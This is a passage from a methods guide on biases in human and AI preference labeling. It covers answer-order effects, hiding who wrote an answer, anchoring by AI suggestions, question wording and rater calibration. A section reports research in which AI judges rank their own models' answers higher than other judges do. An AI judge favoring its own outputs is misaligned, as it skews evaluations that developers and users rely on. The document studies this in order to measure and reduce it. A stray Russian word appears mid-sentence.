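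Repeating pairs with the answers flipped can reveal position bias even when some raters favor the first answer and others the second. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) used this check in *PARIKSHA*, a comparison of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Raters saw two answers on a smartphone, without the models' names, and chose one or declared a tie. Each model appeared equally often in each position, and three people judged every pair. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers flipped, and the verdict stayed the same in more than 90% of them on average.

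This limits how many verdicts position could have decided, since some of the changes reflect ordinary inconsistency. But several features of the study favor consistent verdicts. Each verdict was a majority of three votes, which is steadier than one person's choice. Some models were also far better than others, so position was less likely to affect the choice between them. If the same people judged both versions, they may also have remembered their earlier choices. The result is reassuring about the rankings in that study, but a single rater choosing between two outputs of the same model could well be less consistent.

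### Why a fixed order cannot reveal the problem

All these estimates require some variation in the order. In the complementarity study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the order never varied for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Its data files store the correct option first, and the researchers' screen kept that order, so Option 1 was always right.

People chose Option 1 38.2% of the time on these questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions with randomized options. The researchers interpret the difference as position bias, but Option 1 was also the correct answer, so 38.2% is the participants' accuracy too. People would choose Option 1 this often if they knew about 18% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest, or if they knew none and strongly preferred the first option. We can't use the 20.9% to tell which explanation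 is right, because it comes from different questions, some with a different number of options.

If the options had been in random order, the researchers could have checked how often people chose the first one when it was wrong. The damage was limited because GPQA supplied only 88 of the 952 questions in the main test.

### AI judges

AI judges can have much stronger position bias than people, and the bias varies between models and tasks. Żatuchin examined 27 runs of the experiment on model-written descriptions, where each run covered one model's choices about one set of texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs in a run, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another. GPT-3.5's bias was also inconsistent. In two runs on the same film summaries on the same day, it chose the first text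 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other. These models are now old, so the figures show how large the effect can get rather than how large it is in current judges.

How consistent the verdicts are depends on the pairs as well as the judge. In PARIKSHA, the AI judge GPT-4 was also more than 90% consistent on average when pairs were flipped. One plausible reason is that many of those pairs differed widely in quality, whereas two competent descriptions of the same product may be nearly equal.

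Position also affects judges that score one answer at a time. In the rubric experiment by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, every score appeared equally often in each of the five places in the rubric, so a judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose whichever score came last 31% of the time and whichever came first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, choosing it 28% of the time. An instruction to ignore the order barely changed the size of the position effects.

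The researchers then compared three ways of using ten judgments per answer: the ten balanced rotations, ten random orders, and the same order ten times. They measured how closely the average scores correlated with human ratings for six judges on two datasets.

- Balanced and random orders performed almost identically. The difference in correlation was never more than 0.015.
- Balanced orders detectably beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12 cases, by up to 0.083, and never detectably lost to it. The largest gains came from judges with a strong position bias.
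- Three balanced orders captured about 70% of the gain from ten. Repeating the fixed order ten times captured 8%, because the judge gave nearly the same response each time.

Exact balance therefore adds little once there are several random orders, and a developer with a small budget can simply shuffle.

Balancing the order of answers can change many decisions even when it changes correlation only modestly. When the judges ranked four answers to the same prompt, switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which showed the least position bias overall, changed its winner on 21% to 38%. Ties may explain some of these changes, since a judge that repeats the same whole-number score will often tie two answers, and averaging over orders separates them. But such changes would also be expected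 if position raises some items' scores and lowers others', because these effects can cancel out in an average over all items.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found that a criterion's score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in an average score was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The criteria therefore need to be shuffled as well as the descriptions of the scores.

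A fixed order can also make an automated evaluator look far better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects such an error in its earlier version. The evaluator, a small network rather than a prompted AI judge, used a language model's internal activity to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The original test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator was right on 94.9% of 8,552 pairs. With the replies swapped, it was right on 19.2%. In about three quarters of the pairs, it chose the reply shown first both times.

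The first version included a check for order effects. It swapped the order of the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores from the two orders were negatively correlated, as they should be if the evaluator responds to content. But a constant bonus for the first reply doesn't affect that correlation, so the check could not detect it.

The corrected accuracy depends on how one combines the two orders. Random order would have given 57.1%, the average of the accuracies in each order (94.9% and 19.2%). Kirin scored each pair in both orders, averaged the preferred reply's advantage over the two, and then picked a winner. This cancels the position bonus before the decision and raises accuracy to 64.7%. With random order, the bonus no longer favors the preferred reply on average, but it remains in every score and still causes wrong choices. Human raters report only their choices, so a developer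 cannot average their underlying scores and has to estimate the position bonus from many recorded votes.

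## Does hiding who wrote an answer make the judgment impartial?

Hiding who wrote an answer removes the influence of the author's name, which can be large. But the text still contains clues to authorship, so raters, especially AI judges, can favor a source without seeing its name.

### What to hide, and from whom

Withholding information that could sway a judgment is called blinding, and medical researchers have the most experience with it. Their usual term, "double-blind", is less exact than it sounds. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different accounts of who is kept unaware in a double-blind trial. They propose that researchers instead publish a table of who was blinded, to what, by what method, and whether it held. For preference labels, the first two columns might look like this:

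| Who is blinded | To what | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | The author or model name | They judge the name |
| Raters | Other raters' votes | They follow the majority |
| Raters | The study's hypothesis | They try to confirm it |
| Staff who answer raters' questions | Which model is new | They hint at the answer they hope for |
| Analysts | Which model is which | They exclude data in ways that favor one model |

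*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, warns against using a fixed code, such as A for the drug and B for the placebo, because one accidental disclosure can unblind everyone. A developer who always calls the new model "Model B" takes the same risk.

### The Queneau experiment

To measure how an author's name affects judgments, researchers have to show it to some raters. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the story of a quarrel on a bus 99 times, each in a different style. They took 30 of the styles in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each. They then asked 556 people to judge five pairs each, choosing the passage that better matched the named style. They randomized which passage appeared on the left and whether each participant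 saw no labels, true labels or reversed labels, which swapped the two authors' names. Thirteen AI judges did the same task.

| Condition | People chose the AI text | AI judges chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Reversed minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

If the experiment had included only true labels, Queneau's name would always have appeared with Queneau's text, and nobody could have distinguished a preference for the name from a preference for the text. Comparing true labels with no labels is better, but those groups differed in other ways too. People without labels saw no mention of AI, and they took about 116 seconds to decide, compared with about 90 for people with labels. The groups with true and reversed labels saw the same passages and the same two labels, and only the pairing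 differed. The quality of the texts therefore cancels out, and the 13.7 points are the effect of the labels.

The label works much like screen position in the earlier formula. In log-odds, the AI text scored −0.09 with true labels and 0.47 with reversed ones. Half the difference, 0.28, is the effect of the labels. The average, 0.19, estimates the gap between the texts without labels, and it is close to the 0.21 measured in the blind group. A developer could correct for the labels by averaging over true and reversed ones, but this means deceiving raters, and leaving the labels out is simpler.

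The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so part of the effect could be respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test only with AI judges, using the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and found an effect of similar size. Respect for the author could still explain part of the effect in people.

The lipogram shows how a firm standard can protect a judgment. It is a style that avoids a chosen letter, here "e". The translation of Queneau's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times. AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% of the time when they were told a human wrote it. People chose it less often when told a human wrote it (6 of 33) than with true labels (12 of 31). These numbers are too small to establish that a human label made people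 stricter, but they give no sign of the leniency seen in the AI judges.

### How far the label effect generalizes

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect in people. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paid online workers to compare human and AI texts in three tasks. When the task was to pick the more readable paragraph, workers chose the AI text 51% of the time without labels, 35% with true labels and 68% with reversed ones. The difference between true and reversed labels was 33 points in this task, 37 for news summaries and 32 for persuasive writing. These differences are about as large as the effect in Haverals and Martin's AI judges, so their finding that AI judges are about 2.5 times as biased as people can't be a general rule. One possible reason the online workers showed a larger effect than Haverals and Martin's human judges is that choosing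 by the label takes less effort than reading two texts closely.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice, and labeling it as human-written raised its average quality score from 3.60 to 3.91. The actual author affected ratings more than the label did. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short stories. Unlabeled stories had the lowest average rating, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

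In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Sound comments scored about the same whether they were labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. Fallacious ones averaged about 3.4 out of 5 when labeled as human-written, 2.5 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.4 with no label. For fallacious comments, then, hiding the source made people about as strict as telling them that an AI wrote the comment. The labels barely affected the ratings of three AI models that judged the same comments, the reverse of what happened with Queneau.

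The effect of source labels ranges from nothing to more than 30 points depending on the task, the raters and the wording, so the evidence doesn't support a standard correction. This is a good reason to hide the source instead.

### Hidden names and recognizable answers

AI judges also tend to favor answers from their own model, a bias called self-preference. This bias is easy to mismeasure, because when a judge ranks its own answers first, they may be the best.

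In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) held the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question, with names hidden and the order shuffled. For every answer, the researchers averaged the ranks given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it second, the bias is +3. The quality of the answer cancels out because all eight judges ranked the same text.

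All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the model names visible. On those questions, hiding the names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

The measure makes some judges look fairer than they are, because a judge whose answers already rank near the top can't move them up much further. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could have moved them up by one place at most.

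Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know whether the other judges were right. A judge that ranked its own answer higher than they did may sometimes have identified a merit they missed, or it may have been repeating its own mistake. A model that wrongly rates a drug as the best choice will recommend it when writing and reward that recommendation when judging, whether or not it recognizes its own style.

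Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate the effects of style and belief on self-preference. They used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right. Replacing just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it, which suggests that style was part of the cause. They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose again. With no difference in style left, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. Blinding can't remove this bias, because the judge has to see what an answer claims in order to evaluate it.

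In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then judged the selections without seeing any model-written prose, so they had no style to recognize. With the source hidden, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But the average advantage was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Labeling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made it. Hiding the source was therefore enough to prevent self-preference on average in this task, where the judges had no style cues and probably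 few firm beliefs to defend.

Some measured self-preference is also ordinary error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that judges often choose wrongly on hard questions because they can't tell which answer is better, and that earlier studies counted many of these errors as self-preference. On one set of mathematics problems, their correction cut measured self-preference from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The safest course for a developer is to avoid having a model judge its own answers, or to use judges from several companies and report their results separately, as Ansari and colleagues recommend.

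### Checking whether blinding held

One natural способ to check whether hiding the source worked is to ask raters to guess it. Medical researchers summarize such guesses with Bang's blinding index, the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" counting as neither. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 if everyone guesses right. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, used it in two trials of a procedure on the lining of the womb meant to help couples conceive. Of the women who had the real procedure, 64% guessed so and 13% guessed they had the sham version, giving an index of 0.51. Pain was one likely clue, since the real procedure hurt considerably more.

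Participants can also guess their treatment from the result. Among the women who had the real procedure and guessed at the end of the trial, all nine who had become pregnant guessed that it was real, compared with 29 of the 57 who had not. The trials found no sign that the procedure affected pregnancy, so the women who became pregnant seem to have inferred from the good outcome that their treatment was real. For this reason, *CONSORT 2025* does not require guess tests, and Lang and Stroup call them uninformative once a trial has ended.

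When authorship is hidden, people's guesses about it can be related to what they like. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed an online test in which thousands of people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to guess "human" for a picture they had named as a favorite, after accounting for differences between people and between pictures. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with poems, where people rated the poems before guessing. People may like what they believe is human, or believe that what they like is human, and we can't tell which from these data. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with Czech poetry, has the same ambiguity.

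Poor guessing also doesn't show that raters ignored the source. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, although they found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Raters who make this mistake and also favor human writers will give extra votes to readable text. Blinding would appear to have worked because they guessed poorly, but their beliefs about the source would still affect their votes.

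A guess test can still show whether raters recognize the source from the text. It works best if a separate group does the guessing, so that the question doesn't make the voters think about authorship. Zhu and colleagues asked their blind raters to guess the source before choosing, which may have prompted them to think about it. The developer can then combine the index with a measured label effect to estimate how much bias remains. Suppose raters guess right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, an index of 0.2, and swapping the labels would move votes by 13.7 points, as with Queneau. If a guess influences votes as much as a label does, the remaining bias is 0.2 × 13.7 / 2, or about 1.4 points. With perfect recognition it would be almost 7.

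### When the source is evidence

So far we have treated the source as irrelevant to the target. That is reasonable for a lipogram, which anyone can check by looking for the letter "e", but not for a drug dose that the rater can't check. Suppose that two models disagree about a dose and exactly one is right. If the first model is right 95% of the time and the second 70%, and their errors are independent, the probability that the first is right here is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. A rater who knows the names and these records should favor the first model, but a blinded rater has to go by how convincing each answer sounds.

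Blinding in such a case removes both prejudice about the source and real information about accuracy. The study then measures which text seems better on its own, rather than which answer a reader should trust. *CONSORT 2025* similarly notes that blinding can be inappropriate in medical trials meant to resemble ordinary care, because patients normally know what treatment they are getting. When advice is meant to comfort someone, knowing that a person wrote it may even be part of the benefit.

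For training a reward model, the case for blinding is strong even when the source is informative. Both answers usually come from versions of the same model, so a name would give raters little evidence about which is better. If the answers do come from different models, the reward model typically receives only the text. If raters voted for an answer because of its source's reputation, the reward model would learn to reward whatever features the reputable model's answers share, such as tone or layout, and a less accurate model could learn to imitate them. If raters can't verify a claim, the developer can give them reference material or find raters with the right expertise, which improves the judgment without making it depend on a name.

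Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena hide the models' names until the user has voted, which is a fair way to compare single answers. A model's record of accuracy also matters to someone deciding which chatbot to rely on, but that record has to come from tests with known answers.

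## Can anchors and question wording be designed away?

A developer can remove an anchor by not showing it. An anchor is a value, suggestion or example that raters see before judging and that pulls their judgment toward it, such as a note that an AI judge preferred answer B. Wording and layout can't be removed, because every question has to be worded and laid out somehow. A developer can only choose a version, test others against it, and report which one raters saw.

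Researchers may be tempted to show raters AI suggestions because checking a label seems cheaper than creating one. These suggestions act as anchors, swaying votes much as screen position does. Researchers can randomize position, but an AI's suggestion depends on the text. If an AI judge favors long answers or answers from its own model, it will repeatedly suggest them, and raters who follow it will carry its bias into the human preference labels.

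### How far suggestions move labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this on a task with many defensible answers. The whole experiment collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 raters. In its main part, people read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each quote mentioned. Five people judged each quote in each of four conditions: no suggestions, GPT-4's choices as a plain list of suggested tags, the same list labeled as coming from AI, and GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the screen.

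| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the human labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |
| Quotes with the theme "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain list) |

F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the reference labels had become more like its own. The conclusions about people also changed. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions to a tie for second.

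Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not protect them from anchoring. The suggestions did not save time either. Raters took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the groups with suggestions also had to rate their usefulness.

The experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels, but not that they made them worse. With 20 themes to consider, unaided raters may have overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion may have reminded them. Settling this would take careful expert labels made without suggestions. But a developer who wants to know what people prefer has a problem either way. The developer already has the model's judgments and can combine them with independent human labels later, but can't remove the model's influence from labels made with its suggestions.

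Suggestions also make people less willing to admit that they can't tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. In preference data, the same effect would lead annotators who see no difference between two responses to vote for whichever one the AI suggested instead of reporting a tie.

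### When disagreeing takes more work

A suggestion's influence depends partly on how much work it takes to reject. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had written the answers themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables. The researchers measured performance on the last seven, where four of the figures presented were wrong and three were right.

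The researchers randomly varied three things, which gave eight groups:

- whether people who marked a figure as wrong also had to type in the right one
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75

People rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type a replacement. They missed more errors but also changed fewer figures that were already right. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that adjusted for participants' traits showed no difference. This result depends on the mix of right and wrong figures. If nearly all of them had been wrong, the same reluctance to reject them would have lowered accuracy.

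Many preference interfaces could create this imbalance by accident, for example by requiring a written reason only from raters who overrule the suggested answer. The remedy is to make every choice take the same effort. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether a suggestion is right and another supply corrections.

Neither the quality of the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that money did make people more likely to overrule bad advice. People who had expressed skepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. The study could not assign attitudes at random, so a related trait may explain the difference, but the result suggests that the anchor's pull varies from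 rater to rater. If so, a correction that assumes the same pull for everyone would fail, just as a single position term fails when raters have opposite habits.

*Bias in the Loop* had no group that worked without suggestions, a gap that Beck and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment can therefore show which designs make people accept suggestions more readily, but not how the same people would have done on their own.

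### How to measure the pull of a suggestion

If a developer has a reason to show suggestions, the simplest safeguard is to collect the rater's own judgment first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this sequence, which researchers call the judge-advisor system. Participants make a prediction, see an AI's prediction with an explanation, then make a final prediction. The suggestion for that item cannot affect the initial answer, and the change between the two answers shows how much the person relied on the AI. For preference labels, a developer could train on the initial answers and use the changes to find problems that raters had missed, such as factual errors.

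For numerical estimates, researchers often express reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a doctor first estimates 40%, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 is about right when the advice is independent of the doctor's own estimate and equally reliable.

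Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this idea to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their overall performance. In a regression on the final estimates, the AI's estimate carried almost as much weight as the expert's own earlier one, and it carried more weight under time pressure. Experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion at a rate of about 7%. So experts can still be swayed, although the more experienced participants relied on the AI less.

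These figures probably include some changes that the AI did not cause. People often give a different estimate the second time anyway, and the experts never repeated the task without AI. The regression can also make the AI seem to have influenced an expert when it didn't. If the AI is reasonably accurate, an expert who ignores it and looks at the image again will still tend to give an estimate close to the AI's, because both are estimates of the same tumor.

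Randomizing the suggestion separates its effect from raters' preference between the answers, using the same arithmetic as for screen position. Suppose a coin toss decides which answer the screen recommends, and A wins 70% of votes when the screen recommends A and 50% when it recommends B. The log-odds of a vote for A are then 0.85 and 0. Half the difference, 0.42, is the effect of the suggestion. The average, also 0.42, is the preference for A over B, so A would win about 60% of votes without any suggestion.

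Researchers can check that last figure directly by including a group that sees no suggestions. This group also helps when raters judge before seeing each suggestion, because raters who have seen hundreds of suggestions may learn what the AI tends to choose and let that shape their first judgments. Random suggestions mislead raters about the AI's actual choices, so they suit a small test better than a whole dataset. For most preference labeling, leaving suggestions out takes less work than measuring and correcting for their effect.

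### Why similar agreement does not clear the hints

Some researchers have tested for anchoring by checking whether raters agree with one another about as much with suggestions as without them. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this test in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, for a dataset of possibly hateful posts that combine text with an image. Before judging each post, annotators saw an AI model's labels and explanations for the text alone and for the image alone. The same annotators then labeled 500 new posts without these hints. Agreement on Fleiss' κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. The researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect.

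The conclusion doesn't follow, because κ compares raters with each other and not with the hints. It is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose raters choose between two labels. Without hints, they call 30% of posts hateful, and any two raters agree on 82% of posts. Chance would produce 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% agreement, so κ is 0.57. With hints, they call 42% of posts hateful and agree on 80%. Chance agreement falls to 51%, so κ is 0.59. These κ values match those in the study, but in this example the hints increased the number of hateful labels by 40%.

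Similar agreement is still weak evidence against wholesale copying, because copying normally makes raters agree more, as it did for Schroeder and colleagues. But the annotators in the hate-speech study had already worked with the hints and may have carried the model's standard over to the new posts. The researchers also report that agreement reached 0.94 in both settings after filtering, which is expected because the filtering removed posts on which the annotators hadn't reached a consensus.

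A better test would give the same posts to two randomly assigned groups of new annotators, only one of which sees the hints. The developer would compare how often each group's labels match the hints and how often each group uses each label. If the hints had no effect, both groups' labels would match them equally often.

### The effect of layout and question order

Withholding the hints gives the developer a natural baseline, but wording and layout have no such baseline. Survey researchers have long known that small changes to either can affect answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television than when asked whether the government should "allow" it.

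A 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, summarized in *Annotation Sensitivity*, provided early evidence that this also happens in labeling. When raters answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen, they marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. With separate screens, they marked 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

*Annotation Sensitivity* extended the test to five layouts and produced the ratings that Reiter and colleagues later reanalyzed. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to the layouts and collected three judgments of each tweet in every layout.

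| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The researchers suspect it is the layout developers use most, because it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through the whole batch twice, they applied each label less often if its question came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired by then.

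To see whether these differences affect a trained model, the researchers trained separate copies of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the labels from each layout, then tested every copy on labels from all five. Accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The differences are modest and don't show which layout is best, because the test labels came from the same five layouts and there is no independent record of which tweets are truly offensive.

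The same choice arises when a preference study asks raters for more than one judgment. Raters who score both answers for helpfulness before choosing between them, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, may give helpfulness more weight in the choice than raters who choose first. Measuring any difference would require an experiment that uses both orders.

### Changing the question in a preference task

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far study design can change preferences themselves. Their raters compared short vehicle paths on a map rather than chatbot answers. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

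There are at least two sensible ways to compare such paths. One is partial return, the total points earned so far. The other is regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can be better on partial return but worse on regret. Either measure can serve as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, but if the algorithm is built on a different measure from the one raters used, it will misinterpret their votes. The researchers therefore tried to get raters to use the same measure as the algorithm.

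| Study | What changed | People per group | Did choices move toward the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Trained | Raters learned to calculate and apply one of the rules | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Question | Only the question was different | 9 | Slightly, and significantly only for partial return |

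The numbers displayed in the first study worked as an anchor, because they influenced raters who had not been told to use them. Training also had a strong effect, but only part of it carried over to a new task. When raters learned a rule on one map and then gave preferences in a different game, training still moved their choices toward partial return but no longer toward regret, which is harder to calculate.

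In the third study, the neutral group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others judged which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the "better decision-making" wording. A follow-up on a map with random tunnels shows how hard it is to predict a wording's effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make raters consider where the vehicle would end up as well as the points it had earned. It did so only slightly, and instead moved choices significantly toward regret.

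Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this influence as a tool, but whether it is one depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Asking about decision quality is right if the developer wants labels for decision quality. But if the developer wants to know what people prefer, training people to apply a formula replaces the preferences that the labels should measure.

### What raters believe about the system

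Even with identical questions and screens, raters may interpret the question differently. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people judge a system's behavior partly by what they think it can do. For example, a shortcut along a cliff is a good route for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver.

To test this, they asked people to choose between videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each of 15 pairs, both videos showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for mistakes. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, others had first watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group had watched no video. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: for two people picked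 at random, one from each of these groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse.

The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed 138 after quality checks and balancing the groups, and they used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

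Even if a developer withholds the videos, people still assume something about how well the car drives. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend giving raters accurate information about the system's limits. In their simulations, a learner moved around a grid with a dangerous cliff, and it usually did best when the simulated rater correctly assumed how often it made random moves. But when the learner made random moves 10% of the time, labels that assumed a flawless learner gave better results than labels that assumed the true rate.

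### What an average over wordings estimates

Since no wording is neutral, a developer might write several versions of a question, assign them at random and average the results. This keeps any one version from determining the result, but the average still depends on the wordings used.

Suppose that wording *k* adds *w_k* to *d*, the log-odds that raters would otherwise choose the more detailed answer. We can estimate *d* + *w_k* from the votes under that wording, and averaging over all the wordings gives *d* plus the average *w*. We can therefore estimate how the wordings differ from each other but not *d* itself, because raising *d* by 0.2 and lowering every *w* by 0.2 would predict the same votes. Swapping the order of answers works better because the position effect changes sign, so +δ and −δ cancel. There is no reason to expect the effects of a handful of wordings to add up to zero.

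The average also depends on which wordings the developer included. Suppose the detailed answer about sleep wins 62% of votes when the question is "Which is more helpful?", 55% for "Which do you prefer?" and 51% for "Which would you send to a friend?" The average is 56%. Adding a paraphrase of the helpfulness question that also gives 62% would raise it to 57.5%, even though the raters and the answers are the same.

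More raters won't remove this dependence. The share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the five layouts in *Annotation Sensitivity*. If those layouts were a random sample of all reasonable layouts, the average share would have a standard error of 3.3 / √5, or about 1.5 points, no matter how many people labeled the tweets. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the layouts deliberately.

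Averaging makes most sense for wordings that express the same target. A rater whose choice changes between two such wordings may have no settled opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in a survey of 15 people. The three questions about the sleep answer probably have different targets, so the developer should pick one and keep the others as a check. In either case, the record for each label should include the version of the question and screen that the rater saw, and the published dataset should include the exact text and screenshots, so that others can test whether a result holds when the wording changes. If the same model wins under every version, wording matters little for that comparison. If the winner changes, "people prefer model A" is true only for a particular question, which the developer has to specify.

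## What can rater calibration fix?

Two raters can answer the same question on the same screen and still apply different standards. Calibration is meant to give them a common standard by training them before they start, checking their work as they go, or correcting their scores afterward. It can reduce differences between raters and changes in their standards over time, but not an error that all raters share. It matters more for scores than for side-by-side choices, because a rater's general harshness cancels out when the same person judges both answers.

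### Which rater effects cancel

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than others do. Some raters avoid extreme scores, for example by using only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. A halo effect occurs when one impression affects every score, so a rater who likes an answer's friendly tone also marks it up for accuracy. Raters' judgments can also change with fatigue during a shift, or through drift, a change in their standard over weeks or months.

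Suppose answer A deserves a 5 and answer B a 4.5. A rater who is one point too harsh gives them 4 and 3.5, so A still wins by half a point. If *q* is the score an answer deserves and *s* is the rater's severity,

(*q*_A − *s*) − (*q*_B − *s*) = *q*_A − *q*_B.

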